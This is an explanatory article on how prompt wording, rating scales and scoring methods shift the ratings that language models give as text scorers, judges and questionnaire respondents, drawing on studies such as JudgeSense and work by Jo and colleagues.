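# How prompt wording and rating scales change the scores language models give, and why evaluators need several prompts and models

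## What it means for a language model to give a rating

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Because a model can respond to instructions in ordinary language, researchers can ask it to place something on a scale, for instance to mark a sentence from a news article between 1 (far left) and 5 (far right). The number or ordered label it returns is a rating. Researchers now use ratings for work that once needed human readers, and they treat the numbers much like measurements from any other instrument.

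### Three uses of ratings

Models score texts for researchers who want to know how much of some quality a text has. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had models score the fear of immigration in survey answers, the negativity of campaign advertisements and the amount of grandstanding in congressional hearings. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, did the same for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. A short prompt for this job, similar in form to those of Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, could read:

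> Rate how toxic this comment is from 1 to 7, where 1 = not toxic and 7 = very toxic. Return only JSON, as {"score": number}. Comment: …

JSON is a plain text format that other programs can read without guesswork.

Models also judge the answers of other models. A judge is a language model that rates or classifies a model's output. According to Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a judge takes in the item to evaluate, a criterion such as fluency or safety, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, ranking or label, and it may add an explanation or suggestions for improvement. Developers use these verdicts to compare systems, and also to train new models and to label data, so an error in a judge can spread well beyond one table of results. A prompt for a judge could read:

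> Below are a question, a reference answer and a proposed answer. Rate the accuracy of the proposed answer from 1 (entirely wrong) to 5 (entirely right). Finish with "Score:" and the number.

The remaining job is to answer a questionnaire about oneself. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, built a 48-item questionnaire for language models and sent each item in a separate conversation, so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. Such self-reports feed into safety evaluations and into the debate about whether AI systems have interests of their own. With one of their items, a prompt could read:

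> Answer with one whole number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Statement: "Even little things can make me happy."

Self-reports are the hardest of the three to check. Researchers can compare a model's rating of a comment or an answer with human ratings of the same text, but they have no independent way to measure whether little things make a model happy. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore treat the answers as evidence of how a model presents itself, not of what, if anything, it experiences.

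### From prompt to number

Each of these prompts states a task and a scale, supplies an item, and specifies the form of the reply. The model produces its reply in tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. Jo and colleagues report that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite ignores custom values and that OpenAI tells users to omit the setting when its models reason before answering.

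Next, a program searches the finished text for the number. This is easy when the reply is in JSON, but a reply that includes reasoning may contain several numbers. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, gives "Step 2" and "5 charts" as examples of digits that are not scores. Its extraction program looks for "Score:" and takes the first digit from 1 to 5 after it. As a last resort, it scans backwards from the end of the reply. These rules can change the recorded score, since a program that picked up the 2 in "Step 2" would record a low rating that the model never gave.

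A researcher with access to the token probabilities can skip the written reply and compute a rating from them. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish two ways to do so. One takes the most probable number on the scale. The other takes the average of all the numbers, each weighted by its probability. In the version that Licht and colleagues use, the weighted average is

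s = Σ k · P(k) / Σ P(k),

where k runs over the numbers on the scale and P(k) is the probability of k as the next token. The division corrects for any probability that falls on tokens outside the scale.

Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 5. For answer A, it puts probability 0.45 on 3, 0.40 on 4 and 0.05 on 5, with the remaining 0.10 on tokens that are not ratings. For answer B, it puts 0.30 on 2, 0.50 on 3 and 0.10 on 4, with the same remainder. The most probable rating is 3 for both answers, but the weighted average, divided by 0.9 to exclude the tokens that are not ratings, is 3.2/0.9, or about 3.6, for A and 2.5/0.9, or about 2.8, for B.

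Averaging the possible ratings by their probabilities has practical limits. Some models split a two-digit number into two tokens, which is why Licht and colleagues chose a scale from 1 to 9. Some interfaces return only the 20 most probable tokens, so evaluators must assume a probability for any number outside that list; *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* uses one in 100,000. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, the average is almost exactly that number, so calculating it adds little.

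### Refusals and unreadable answers

Not every reply contains a rating. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that measures how rewording prompts affects judges, sorts each reply into a verdict, a refusal or a malformed answer. Malformed answers include numbers outside the scale, scores written in words when the program expects digits, and replies that stop before the score appears. Evaluators usually drop them. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), for example, logs and excludes every reply from which its program cannot extract one clear integer between 1 and 10. It justifies the exclusion on the grounds that failures stay below 3% for every judge and are similar across the conditions compared.

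Dropping unreadable replies can distort the result when they are more common for some models or conditions than for others. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages influence judges, 7.09% of replies contained no readable yes or no. The share was 28.4% for the model Qwen3 30B and 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and it also differed between experimental conditions. Researchers can, as *AMEL* does, fill in the missing answers in the way most favourable to the finding, then in the least favourable way, and report both results. The resulting range is wide, but it does not depend on a guess about why the answers are missing.

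Refusals need to be handled separately from ratings. A judge that scores an answer under one wording and refuses under another has given only one rating, so *JudgeSense* does not count the pair as a disagreement. It also does not treat refusal as a verdict, because a judge that refused everything would then look perfectly consistent. Excluding refusals can leave judges with scores for different sets of items, so *JudgeSense* repeats the comparison on the items that all the judges answered. It also reports a figure in which each refusal counts as a disagreement.

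Refusals can also go unnoticed. In the evaluation of a Brazilian-Portuguese model described in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), the judge refused to score two of the six safety items, regardless of the answer. The software computed the safety average from the other four, and the original report didn't indicate that any scores were missing. The paper recommends that evaluators publish the judge's refusal rate for each item.

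### Base and instruction-tuned models

How often a model gives a usable rating depends heavily on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question, since both occur in its training documents. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, as nearly all public chatbots have. These models are designed to take input in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's message begins and ends.

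In a pilot with one base model, Plisiecki and colleagues obtained usable answers about 5% of the time with a chat template and about 50% with plain text. When they restricted the software to selecting only numbers on the scale, every answer was usable. However, a base model under this restriction cannot refuse or produce an unreadable reply, whereas an instruction-tuned model that answers freely can do either. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the answering method, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

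### Scales, anchors and rescaling

A number on a rating scale has no meaning until someone defines it, and the words that define it are called its anchor. Jo and colleagues anchor all five points of their political scale, from "far left" through "neutral" to "far right". Vaugrante and Hagendorff's shortest sentiment prompt anchors only 1, 4 and 7, so the model has to infer what the other points mean. Some prompts add a rubric, which gives written criteria for what the rater should look at and what each score requires.

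Researchers often call any short ordered rating scale a Likert scale, though the term more strictly refers to answers such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". These scales are ordinal, meaning their points have an order but are not necessarily equally spaced. The step from "neutral" to "right" may be larger or smaller than the step from "right" to "far right". Averaging ratings is common and convenient, but it treats the steps as equal, which can matter when a result rests on a difference of a few tenths of a point.

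To compare ratings from different scales, researchers first convert them to a common range. If r is the rating and a and b are the lowest and highest points of the scale, the rescaled rating is

z = (r − a)/(b − a).

The result is 0 at the bottom of any scale and 1 at the top. A rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. A centred scale has negative and positive numbers around zero. On a centred scale from −2 to +2, a rating of +1 becomes (1 + 2)/(2 + 2), which is also 0.75.

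Vaugrante and Hagendorff instead convert their ratings to the range from 1 to 7, so 0.75 on the range from 0 to 1 becomes 5.5, and a gap of 0.10 becomes 0.6 points. Some questionnaire statements are reverse-keyed, which means that agreeing with them counts against the trait. For these, the researcher replaces z with 1 − z before adding up the answers.

The formula only matches positions on the two scales. Experiments are needed to test whether a model uses +1 on the centred scale and 4 on the other to express the same judgment.

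### Reliability and validity

Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a distinction from the social sciences between two ways a rating can go wrong. Random error makes a rating less reliable, so repeating the same procedure can give a different result. Systematic error makes it less valid, so the result may not reflect the concept the researcher means to measure. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because its ratings would not depend on the answers.

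The simplest test of reliability is to run the same prompt twice and count how often the rating doesn't change, which is called repeat agreement. The equivalent for human raters is to ask the same person again later, but few projects do this, according to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026).

Evidence that ratings are valid has to come from outside the ratings. For text scores and model judges, it usually comes from agreement with human raters, but *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 254 of the 679 surveyed papers with model judges make this comparison. Such agreement is imperfect evidence because, as Chehbouni and colleagues point out, human ratings often rest on vague instructions and shifting definitions. A judge may therefore agree with people without anyone knowing what their ratings have in common. For questionnaires, the natural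 outside evidence is behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire that gave stable, reliable results, although four of its five traits failed to predict how the models behaved.

### Four sources of variation

A rating of the same item can change with chance in generation, the wording of the prompt, the scale and the model. Chance affects the rating when the software draws tokens at random. Wording covers the phrasing and layout of the request, and two versions that should mean the same are called prompt variants. The scale consists of the available numbers and their anchors. A model's scale sensitivity is the change in its ratings of the same items when only the scale changes. Models differ because developers train them on different data and towards different behaviour. A design is one combination of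 model, prompt and scale, so two wordings, two scales and three models make twelve designs.

Developers and researchers cite ratings as evidence that one AI system is safer, more accurate or less biased than another. If an equally reasonable evaluation design would have reversed the ranking, the claim reflects the choice of design rather than a difference between the systems.

A researcher can find what caused a change in ratings by varying only the wording, the scale or the model. Chance is harder to remove, but researchers can measure its effect by repeating runs. Suppose a new wording changes 20 ratings out of 100. If a second run of the old wording changes 18, the new wording may have had very little effect. If the second run changes none, the new wording is the likely cause of all 20.

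## How rewording the instruction changes the rating

A judge may give a summary a 3 under one wording of the instruction and a 4 under another. The rewording may have caused the change, or the judge's probabilities may already have been split between the two scores. *JudgeSense* separates these explanations for 25 judges on 880 items, each with two instructions that should ask for the same judgement.

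### The experiment

The items come from four collections that people had already labelled. In the factuality task, the judge decides whether a statement is correct (250 items). In the coherence task, it rates how well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 (250 items). In the other two tasks, it picks which of two passages is more relevant to a medical query (250 items) and which of two chatbot responses is better (130 items). Judges often favour whichever text comes first, so *JudgeSense* presents every pair in both orders.

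Each task has five instructions, and each item receives two of them. One factuality pair is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO". The statement being judged stays exactly the same. The judges are models from eight companies, including versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, but no OpenAI model. All but one run at temperature zero, the setting that makes their answers least random.

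### Subtracting repeat disagreement

Each judge evaluates an item four times, twice under each wording. Let W be the share of items that get the same answer under both wordings, and let R be the repeat agreement, averaged over the two wordings. The effect of rewording is

E = W − R.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating under both wordings for 79.2% of summaries, and its repeat agreement, with the prompt unchanged, was 99.8%. The effect of rewording was therefore −0.206, or about 21 extra disagreements per 100 summaries. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating under both wordings for only 61.6% of summaries, but its repeat agreement was also low, at 67.0%. Its rewording effect was therefore smaller, at −0.054, and most of its disagreement also occurred when the prompt had not changed.

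E concerns reliability, not accuracy. A short calculation shows what it captures. For one item, let p(k) be the probability that the judge returns answer k under the first wording, and q(k) the probability under the second. If each run is an independent draw, the two wordings agree with probability Σ p(k)q(k). Two runs of the first wording agree with probability Σ p(k)², and two runs of the second with probability Σ q(k)². Subtracting the average of these two from the agreement across wordings gives

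E = Σ p(k)q(k) − ½[Σ p(k)² + Σ q(k)²] = −½ Σ [p(k) − q(k)]².

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the true effect cannot be above zero. Small positive estimates, such as +0.019 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the preference task, occur because the number of items is limited. The true effect is exactly zero only if both wordings produce identical probabilities for every item, which is very unlikely. *JudgeSense* therefore tests whether the effect is large enough to matter, with a minimum of 0.02, or two extra disagreements per 100 items. It set this threshold after the first judge's results were known, so it is a stated standard rather than a prediction made in advance.

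### Why low repeat agreement hides the effect

Subtracting R removes chance disagreement, but it can also make an inconsistent judge look stable. For example, two judges' average ratings might each rise by 0.4 points when the wording changes. The first judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the new wording moves 40 of 100 summaries from 3 to 4. Its W is 0.60, its R is 1 and its effect is −0.40. The second judge gives every summary a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, and the new wording changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8. Its W is 0.44, its R is 0.60 and its effect is only −0.16, because its answers already varied when the same prompt was repeated.

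When *JudgeSense* ran Haiku in batches of 50 items through an agent harness (a program that handles the calls to the model), W on coherence fell from 0.792 to 0.560 and R fell from 0.998 to 0.684. The measured effect shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, although the judge had become less consistent by both measures. In an earlier pilot, a wrong setting had lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hidden the effect completely.

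*JudgeSense* therefore reports results with repeat agreement below 0.90 but does not interpret them. This excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task that have an estimate. The rule can bias the average effects because R is part of how each effect is calculated. Including the 11 combinations would change the average effect on coherence from −0.181 to −0.158, and the averages for the other tasks by no more than 0.005. None of the main conclusions depends on the rule.

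### Results for the four tasks

*JudgeSense* averages the effects for the remaining judges, weighting each equally. To calculate the average's uncertainty, it groups the judges by the company that trained them. Seven of the 25 are Qwen models from Alibaba, and models from one company often share training data and methods. If that training makes all seven sensitive to a phrase, counting them as separate evidence would exaggerate how widespread the sensitivity is.

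| Task | Possible answers | Judges (companies) | Average effect | Standard error | Larger than 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 (6) | −0.181 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 (8) | −0.057 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 (7) | −0.045 | 0.012 | Not established |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 (8) | −0.034 | 0.010 | Not established |

Rewording the instruction reduced agreement on all four tasks. Grouping by company leaves the averages unchanged but makes the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. Without this grouping, all four effects would have passed the threshold. An effect marked "not established" may still exist, since more than half of the individual relevance results came from too few items to detect an effect of the size they showed.

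An earlier version of *JudgeSense* shows why the grouping matters. It concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge, but its three judges were all from Anthropic and looked alike because they were related. With 25 judges, the effects on coherence alone span 0.270 from judge to judge, while the typical judge's effects span 0.146 across the four tasks, and *JudgeSense* has withdrawn the claim.

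### Why coherence ratings change most

Rewording the instruction had the largest effect on coherence ratings for 14 of the 16 judges whose results *JudgeSense* could interpret on every task. One reason is that a slight shift in a judge's probabilities is more likely to change its answer when there are five possible answers than when there are two, and most of the changes were by a single point.

To test this explanation, *JudgeSense* merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", then recalculated the effect. It shrank from −0.181 to −0.074, so the width of the scale accounts for nearly three fifths of the original. Splitting the scale at another point would change that share somewhat. The remaining effect is still about 1.3 times the effect on factuality.

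The smaller effects on two-answer tasks may understate how much the wording affects the judge. If rewording the instruction lowers the judge's probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.60, it will still answer "yes" at temperature zero, so the recorded answer won't show the change.

The vagueness of the criterion also seems to matter. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models five wordings of each instruction across 12 datasets. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Running an identical prompt five times at almost zero temperature gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 in their results table, although their text gives 0.24.

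In that table, ratings from 1 to 5 of whether evidence supports an answer had a kappa of 0.69. Yes-or-no questions about whether a chatbot reply was interesting, specific, understandable or good had kappas between 0.26 and 0.39. The judgements on the wider scale were more stable here, probably because the criterion was more concrete. The comparison is imperfect, because kappa can be low when nearly every item receives the same answer, even if rewording the instruction rarely changes that answer.

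Subasic and colleagues also reran the same prompts at a temperature of 0.7, and kappa fell to 0.39. Repeating a prompt at that temperature produced about as much disagreement as rewording it did at a temperature near zero.

### What makes two prompts equivalent

These results show sensitivity to wording only if the two instructions ask for the same thing. If they ask for different things, a judge that changes its answer may just be following the instructions.

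The first version of *JudgeSense*, now withdrawn, shows how a faulty prompt can make judges falsely appear sensitive to wording. Most of its factuality instructions asked whether a response was accurate, but one asked whether it contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "yes". A judge that understood both questions would give opposite answers, and the benchmark recorded this as a disagreement. The apparent sensitivity was almost the same for every judge, which suggests that the fault was in the prompts rather than the models.

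That version had two other serious faults. It always placed the correct candidate first in the two-text tasks, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked accurate and perfectly stable. It also included 75 items that were written into its code but described as coming from established benchmarks. All *JudgeSense* results here come from the rebuilt version.

The rebuilt version automatically checks that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers, give each answer the same meaning, use the task's vocabulary and differ by more than a trivial edit. These checks would catch the reversed question, but they cannot show that "factually correct" and "accurate" set the same standard, and no independent group of people rated the 40 pairs for equivalence. Some pairs also differ in layout or reading difficulty. In one relevance pair, the query starts almost halfway through one template and near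 the beginning of the other.

Wording can also change whether a program can read the reply. On the relevance task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable replies to 32.7% of the prompts it attempted in one set of wordings and 12.2% in the other. *JudgeSense* counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement, so these failures look like changes of verdict. Two of the five relevance instructions ask for A or B without saying to reply with nothing else, which may explain part of the difference. *JudgeSense* doesn't treat this result as evidence about wording. Unreadable replies cannot explain the coherence result, since no judge gave them to more than 0.8% of the coherence prompts.

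Researchers can instead ask people whether two prompts are equivalent. Subasic and colleagues had three annotators rate how closely pairs of instructions matched in the evaluation they requested, and the average score was 76 out of 100. Some pairs may therefore differ in meaning. For example, one instruction asks whether a response is "understandable", and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense technical explanation could be understandable without being easy, so a rater could reasonably answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

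They also measured similarity with a language model that represents each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers. The average similarity was 0.93 out of 1, but more similar prompts did not produce more consistent ratings. Nearly all the pairs were about equally similar, so this is only weak evidence that similarity doesn't matter, but it does show that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that two prompts are interchangeable.

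The number of words changed in an instruction is a poor guide to how much the rating will change. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring the clauses of a prompt about investors shifted the annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by 3 points, which was within the range of chance. This result comes from one prompt, so it doesn't show that synonyms are generally safe. Subasic and colleagues examined six features of their instructions, including the role assigned to the judge, the layout of the criteria and the level of formality, and none reliably increased agreement between models.

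### The objection that scoring methods create the sensitivity

Much of the earlier evidence on wording comes from models answering test questions rather than judging answers. In 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues found that formatting choices alone could change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some benchmarks, according to *JudgeSense*. Mizrahi and colleagues later found that paraphrasing the instructions could change the ranking of models.

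Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. One common method, log-likelihood scoring, ignores the written reply and takes the most probable option. If a prompt asks for a reply such as "I have chosen option B", a model that follows the instruction may put little probability on any option as its first token. The most probable option may then be a poor guide to the answer the model would have written.

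Another method scores an answer by its word overlap with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", the answer gets only half credit. A prompt that encourages models to write numbers as words would then seem to make them less accurate.

Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Where a conventional scoring method existed, they scored the answers both with it and with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and labelled the two answers as matching or not. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point.

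The models' ranking also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Each row compares the two scoring methods on the same set of models.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Scoring by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
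| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The result for MATH helps explain the others. Its conventional scoring program already checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal, so the judge had nothing to correct. Stable scores therefore require a method that recognises equivalent answers, which can be a judge or a program like the one for MATH.

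These findings cast doubt on the largest reported effects of wording, but wording still has some effect. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation for the four open models was only 0.50 even with a judge scoring the answers. It rose to 0.90 when Hua and colleagues added three commercial models, but a large gap between strong and weak models can keep a ranking stable even when similar models swap positions.

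The same study also found some remaining sensitivity when three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time, while at least one template changed the outcome for the other 27%. On ARC-Challenge, the outcome changed for 7 of the 50 questions, although Gemma 2's overall accuracy hardly moved. Average accuracy can stay stable even when individual answers change, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

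*JudgeSense* accepts the criticism of rigid scoring but argues that this criticism leaves the judge's own sensitivity unmeasured. Hua and colleagues reworded the questions for the models under test and got nearly identical results with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, but they did not compare different wordings of the judge's instruction. Their judges also had an unusually easy task, since they only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference.

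Even with a reference answer, a judge can be sensitive to how its instruction is worded. When Subasic and colleagues had judges rate correctness from 1 to 5 against a known answer, the average kappa across wordings was 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. Using a judge can remove a large source of error but add another, whose size depends on the judge and the task.

### Are people as sensitive?

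Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on wording. Respondents may answer differently when asked whether to "forbid" something than when asked whether to "not allow" it, even though the outcome would be the same. A model that reacts to wording might therefore be reproducing a human tendency.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether rewording survey questions affects models' answers as it affects people's. They used 2,578 pairs of questions and nine models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. In some pairs, the wording differed in a way known to affect people's answers, such as a leading phrase or a reversed order of options. In others, one version had typing errors or scrambled letters, which earlier research had found not to affect people's answers. No model showed all five of the human tendencies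 tested, and every model's answers changed significantly in response to at least some of the errors. The researchers took the human patterns from earlier studies and did not ask people the new questions, so they could compare the direction of the effects but not their size.

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open models the same instructions for rating how offensive texts were and identifying the emotions they expressed. For each task, people received a basic instruction or one of nine variants, and nobody saw more than one. Ten people answered each combination of instruction and text, and each model answered each combination 100 times.

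The study measured how far the distribution of answers under each variant differed from the distribution under the basic instruction, with 0 meaning the two were identical. The average difference was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. This does not show that people were more sensitive, because ten answers give only a rough picture of a distribution, and two groups of ten can differ considerably even under the same instruction. A second group given the basic instruction would have shown the size of that difference, as the repeated prompts do in *JudgeSense*.

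The human differences varied little between instructions, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard deviation for models was 0.14, as some variants barely affected them and others affected them a great deal.

Statistical tests found that 8 of the 18 variants changed people's answers, compared with about one expected by chance. Offensiveness ratings changed with two alternative sets of labels, reversed labels, added definitions and a request for people to state their confidence. Emotion ratings changed with substitute labels, one version with misspelled labels and an instruction to be careful. Capitalising labels or replacing "or" with "and" had no clear effect. Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than models. These tests are compatible with that conclusion, but it does not mean that people are immune to either.

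Other comparisons also suggest that models are, on average, more sensitive than people to rewording. Subasic and colleagues gave ten annotators the same reworded instructions as their model judges, across 650 examples. The annotators' kappa was 0.80, while the models averaged 0.40. However, the human figure had been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and kappa can normally fall below zero, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

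Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, varied the structure of a task while keeping the wording constant. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under different designs, such as asking about both together or separately. In an earlier study, people had labelled the same tweets under five designs. The share of tweets labelled offensive varied 1.4 times as much across the models' designs as across the human ones, and the share labelled hate speech varied 1.9 times as much. These ratios are approximate because the two sets of designs were not identical.

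### What follows if people shift too

People are also sensitive to wording, which helps to interpret a model's sensitivity but doesn't make it harmless. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) notes that survey researchers check for wording effects in people with split-sample tests, which give different wordings to randomly chosen groups.

The same method can test whether two prompts are equivalent. Suppose people and a model both rate responses lower when the question changes from "understandable" to "clear and easy to comprehend". The second wording probably sets a higher standard, and a model that ignored the difference would be a worse rater. The researcher should then choose the wording that fits the concept being measured, because averaging the two would mix different concepts. If only the model's ratings change, the model is more likely to be the cause. The test needs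 enough people to detect a shift, because small groups can give similar ratings even when the wording matters.

Human labels also depend on the instruction people were given. If a researcher tests a model judge against labels that people gave under a different wording, some disagreement may come from the instructions rather than the judge. Li and colleagues found that people and models generally answered more alike when both got the same instruction. A fair comparison therefore uses the same wording for both, and the agreement it finds applies to that wording.

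Testing an instruction on people cannot replace testing it on the model. Reiter and colleagues compared a joint question about offensive language and hate speech with separate questions about each. The joint question lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 percentage points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points.

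## How the numbers on the scale change the rating

Changing the rating scale in a prompt can change the ratings even when the rest of the wording stays the same. Toxicity researchers, for example, have asked models for any number from 0 to 1 or for a whole number from 1 to 5, and readers may compare the findings as if the scale made no difference. Jo and colleagues tested whether it does by having five models rate the same texts on 16 scales.

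### Sixteen scales for the same texts

The scales differ in format, length and sign. Each of the eight ranges below comes in two formats, one that accepts only whole numbers and a continuous one that also accepts decimals. The ranges are 3, 5, 11 or 21 points long and are either centred on zero or start at 0 or 1.

| Points | Centred | Not centred |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 to +1 | 1 to 3 |
| 5 | −2 to +2 | 1 to 5 |
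| 11 | −5 to +5 | 0 to 10 |
| 21 | −10 to +10 | 0 to 20 |

A model can answer 1.7 on a continuous scale from 1 to 3, so the number of points on such a scale describes only the distance between its ends.

The models were GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash. Each rated the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from news articles, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The models used every scale twice, once with a short prompt and once with a rubric that split the quality being rated into parts, such as insults and threats for toxicity.

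Jo and colleagues isolated the effect of each feature by comparing only scales that match in the other two. This gives 40 pairs, of which 8 differ in format, 24 in length and 8 in whether the scale is centred. Comparing each pair across three tasks, two prompts and five models gives 1,200 comparisons.

Eight of the 24 length comparisons also change the lowest score, as when a 1–5 scale becomes a 0–10 scale. This change can affect people's answers. Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, describe a Pew Research Center experiment in which renumbering a left-right scale from 0–6 to 1–7 moved answers towards the lower end.

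### How far the ratings move

Jo and colleagues first rescale every rating to the range from 0 to 1. For two scales s and t, the numerical shift is the average distance between the two rescaled ratings of the same text:

shift = (1/N) Σ |z(s) − z(t)|,

where N is the number of texts. They also divide the range into equal thirds, which for toxicity mean "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic". The category shift is the share of texts that land in a different third when the scale changes. The two measures can disagree. A text that moves from 0.32 to 0.35 has hardly shifted but changes category, while one that moves from 0.70 to 1 has shifted a long way and stays in the top third.

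| Feature changed | Average numerical shift | Texts that change category |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Length | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Centred or not | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A shift of 0.10 is one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither measure subtracts the disagreement that two runs on the same scale would produce. The three open models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so chance accounts for an unknown part of these figures.

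Rounding accounts for another part. On a whole-number scale with three points, the only possible rescaled ratings are 0, 0.5 and 1, so a text that would get 0.7 on the continuous version must get a different rating. If the continuous ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model rounded each one to the nearest available value, the average shift would be 0.125, and one text in six would change category. The measured shift between formats on three-point scales was 0.146, which is not much larger.

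On a 21-point scale, however, the same rounding would produce an average shift of about 0.01 and move fewer than 2% of texts into another category. The measured shift was 0.078, and between 18% and 20% of texts changed category at every scale length. The calculation is rough because real ratings cluster at the midpoint and at whole numbers, but rounding clearly explains little of these changes on long scales.

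The format also affects how much the other features matter. Changing a scale's length shifted ratings by 0.128 on whole-number scales and 0.068 on continuous ones, which is expected if short whole-number scales force ratings to move. Centring had a larger effect on continuous scales, where it changed the category of 24.4% of texts, compared with 16.3% on whole-number scales.

### Why the task matters more than the model

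The effect of the scale depends a lot on what the model is rating. For toxicity, 29% to 40% of comments changed category, depending on which feature changed. The range was 13% to 15% of sentences for political leaning and 8% to 10% of reviews for sentiment. Across the 1,200 comparisons, the task accounted for 58.9% of the variation in category shifts and the model for 1.3%. The rubric made almost no difference.

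The pair of scales explained the most variation in the numerical shift (40.3%), followed by the task (29.7%). The task mattered more than the pair of scales for changes in category, which may be due to how the ratings were distributed. Most film reviews got ratings in the top or bottom third, and a review rated 0.9 can move by 0.1 in either direction without changing category. A small shift can change the category of a text rated closer to a boundary.

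More reasoning did not remove the problem. Jo and colleagues reran the three open models at higher reasoning settings. The average numerical shift fell by 0.006 to 0.016 from the lowest setting to the highest, depending on the feature. For Qwen3.8 27B, the share of texts that changed category with the length of the scale rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

### The problem with centred scales

Toxicity ratings changed most when the scale became centred. The models placed 12% to 22% of comments in the top third of continuous scales that were not centred, compared with 47% to 52% on continuous scales that were. Chance cannot explain this difference, because random changes in individual ratings would not move the whole distribution so far in one direction. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report a matching result for a scale from −3 to +3.

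The likely cause is that zero usually means there is none of something, so a model may answer 0 for a harmless comment such as "Thanks for the link". On a scale from 0 to 10, the rescaled rating is (0 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0, which is correct. On a scale from −5 to +5, where "not toxic" is −5, the same answer becomes (0 + 5)/(5 + 5) = 0.5, and the researcher's program records the comment as moderately toxic.

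The error also affects comments that are toxic. A model that treats 0 as "not toxic" has only the upper half of the centred scale left for everything from mild rudeness to threats:

| What the model means | Answer on 0 to 10 | Rescaled | Answer on −5 to +5 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 0 | 0 (low) | 0 | 0.5 (middle) |
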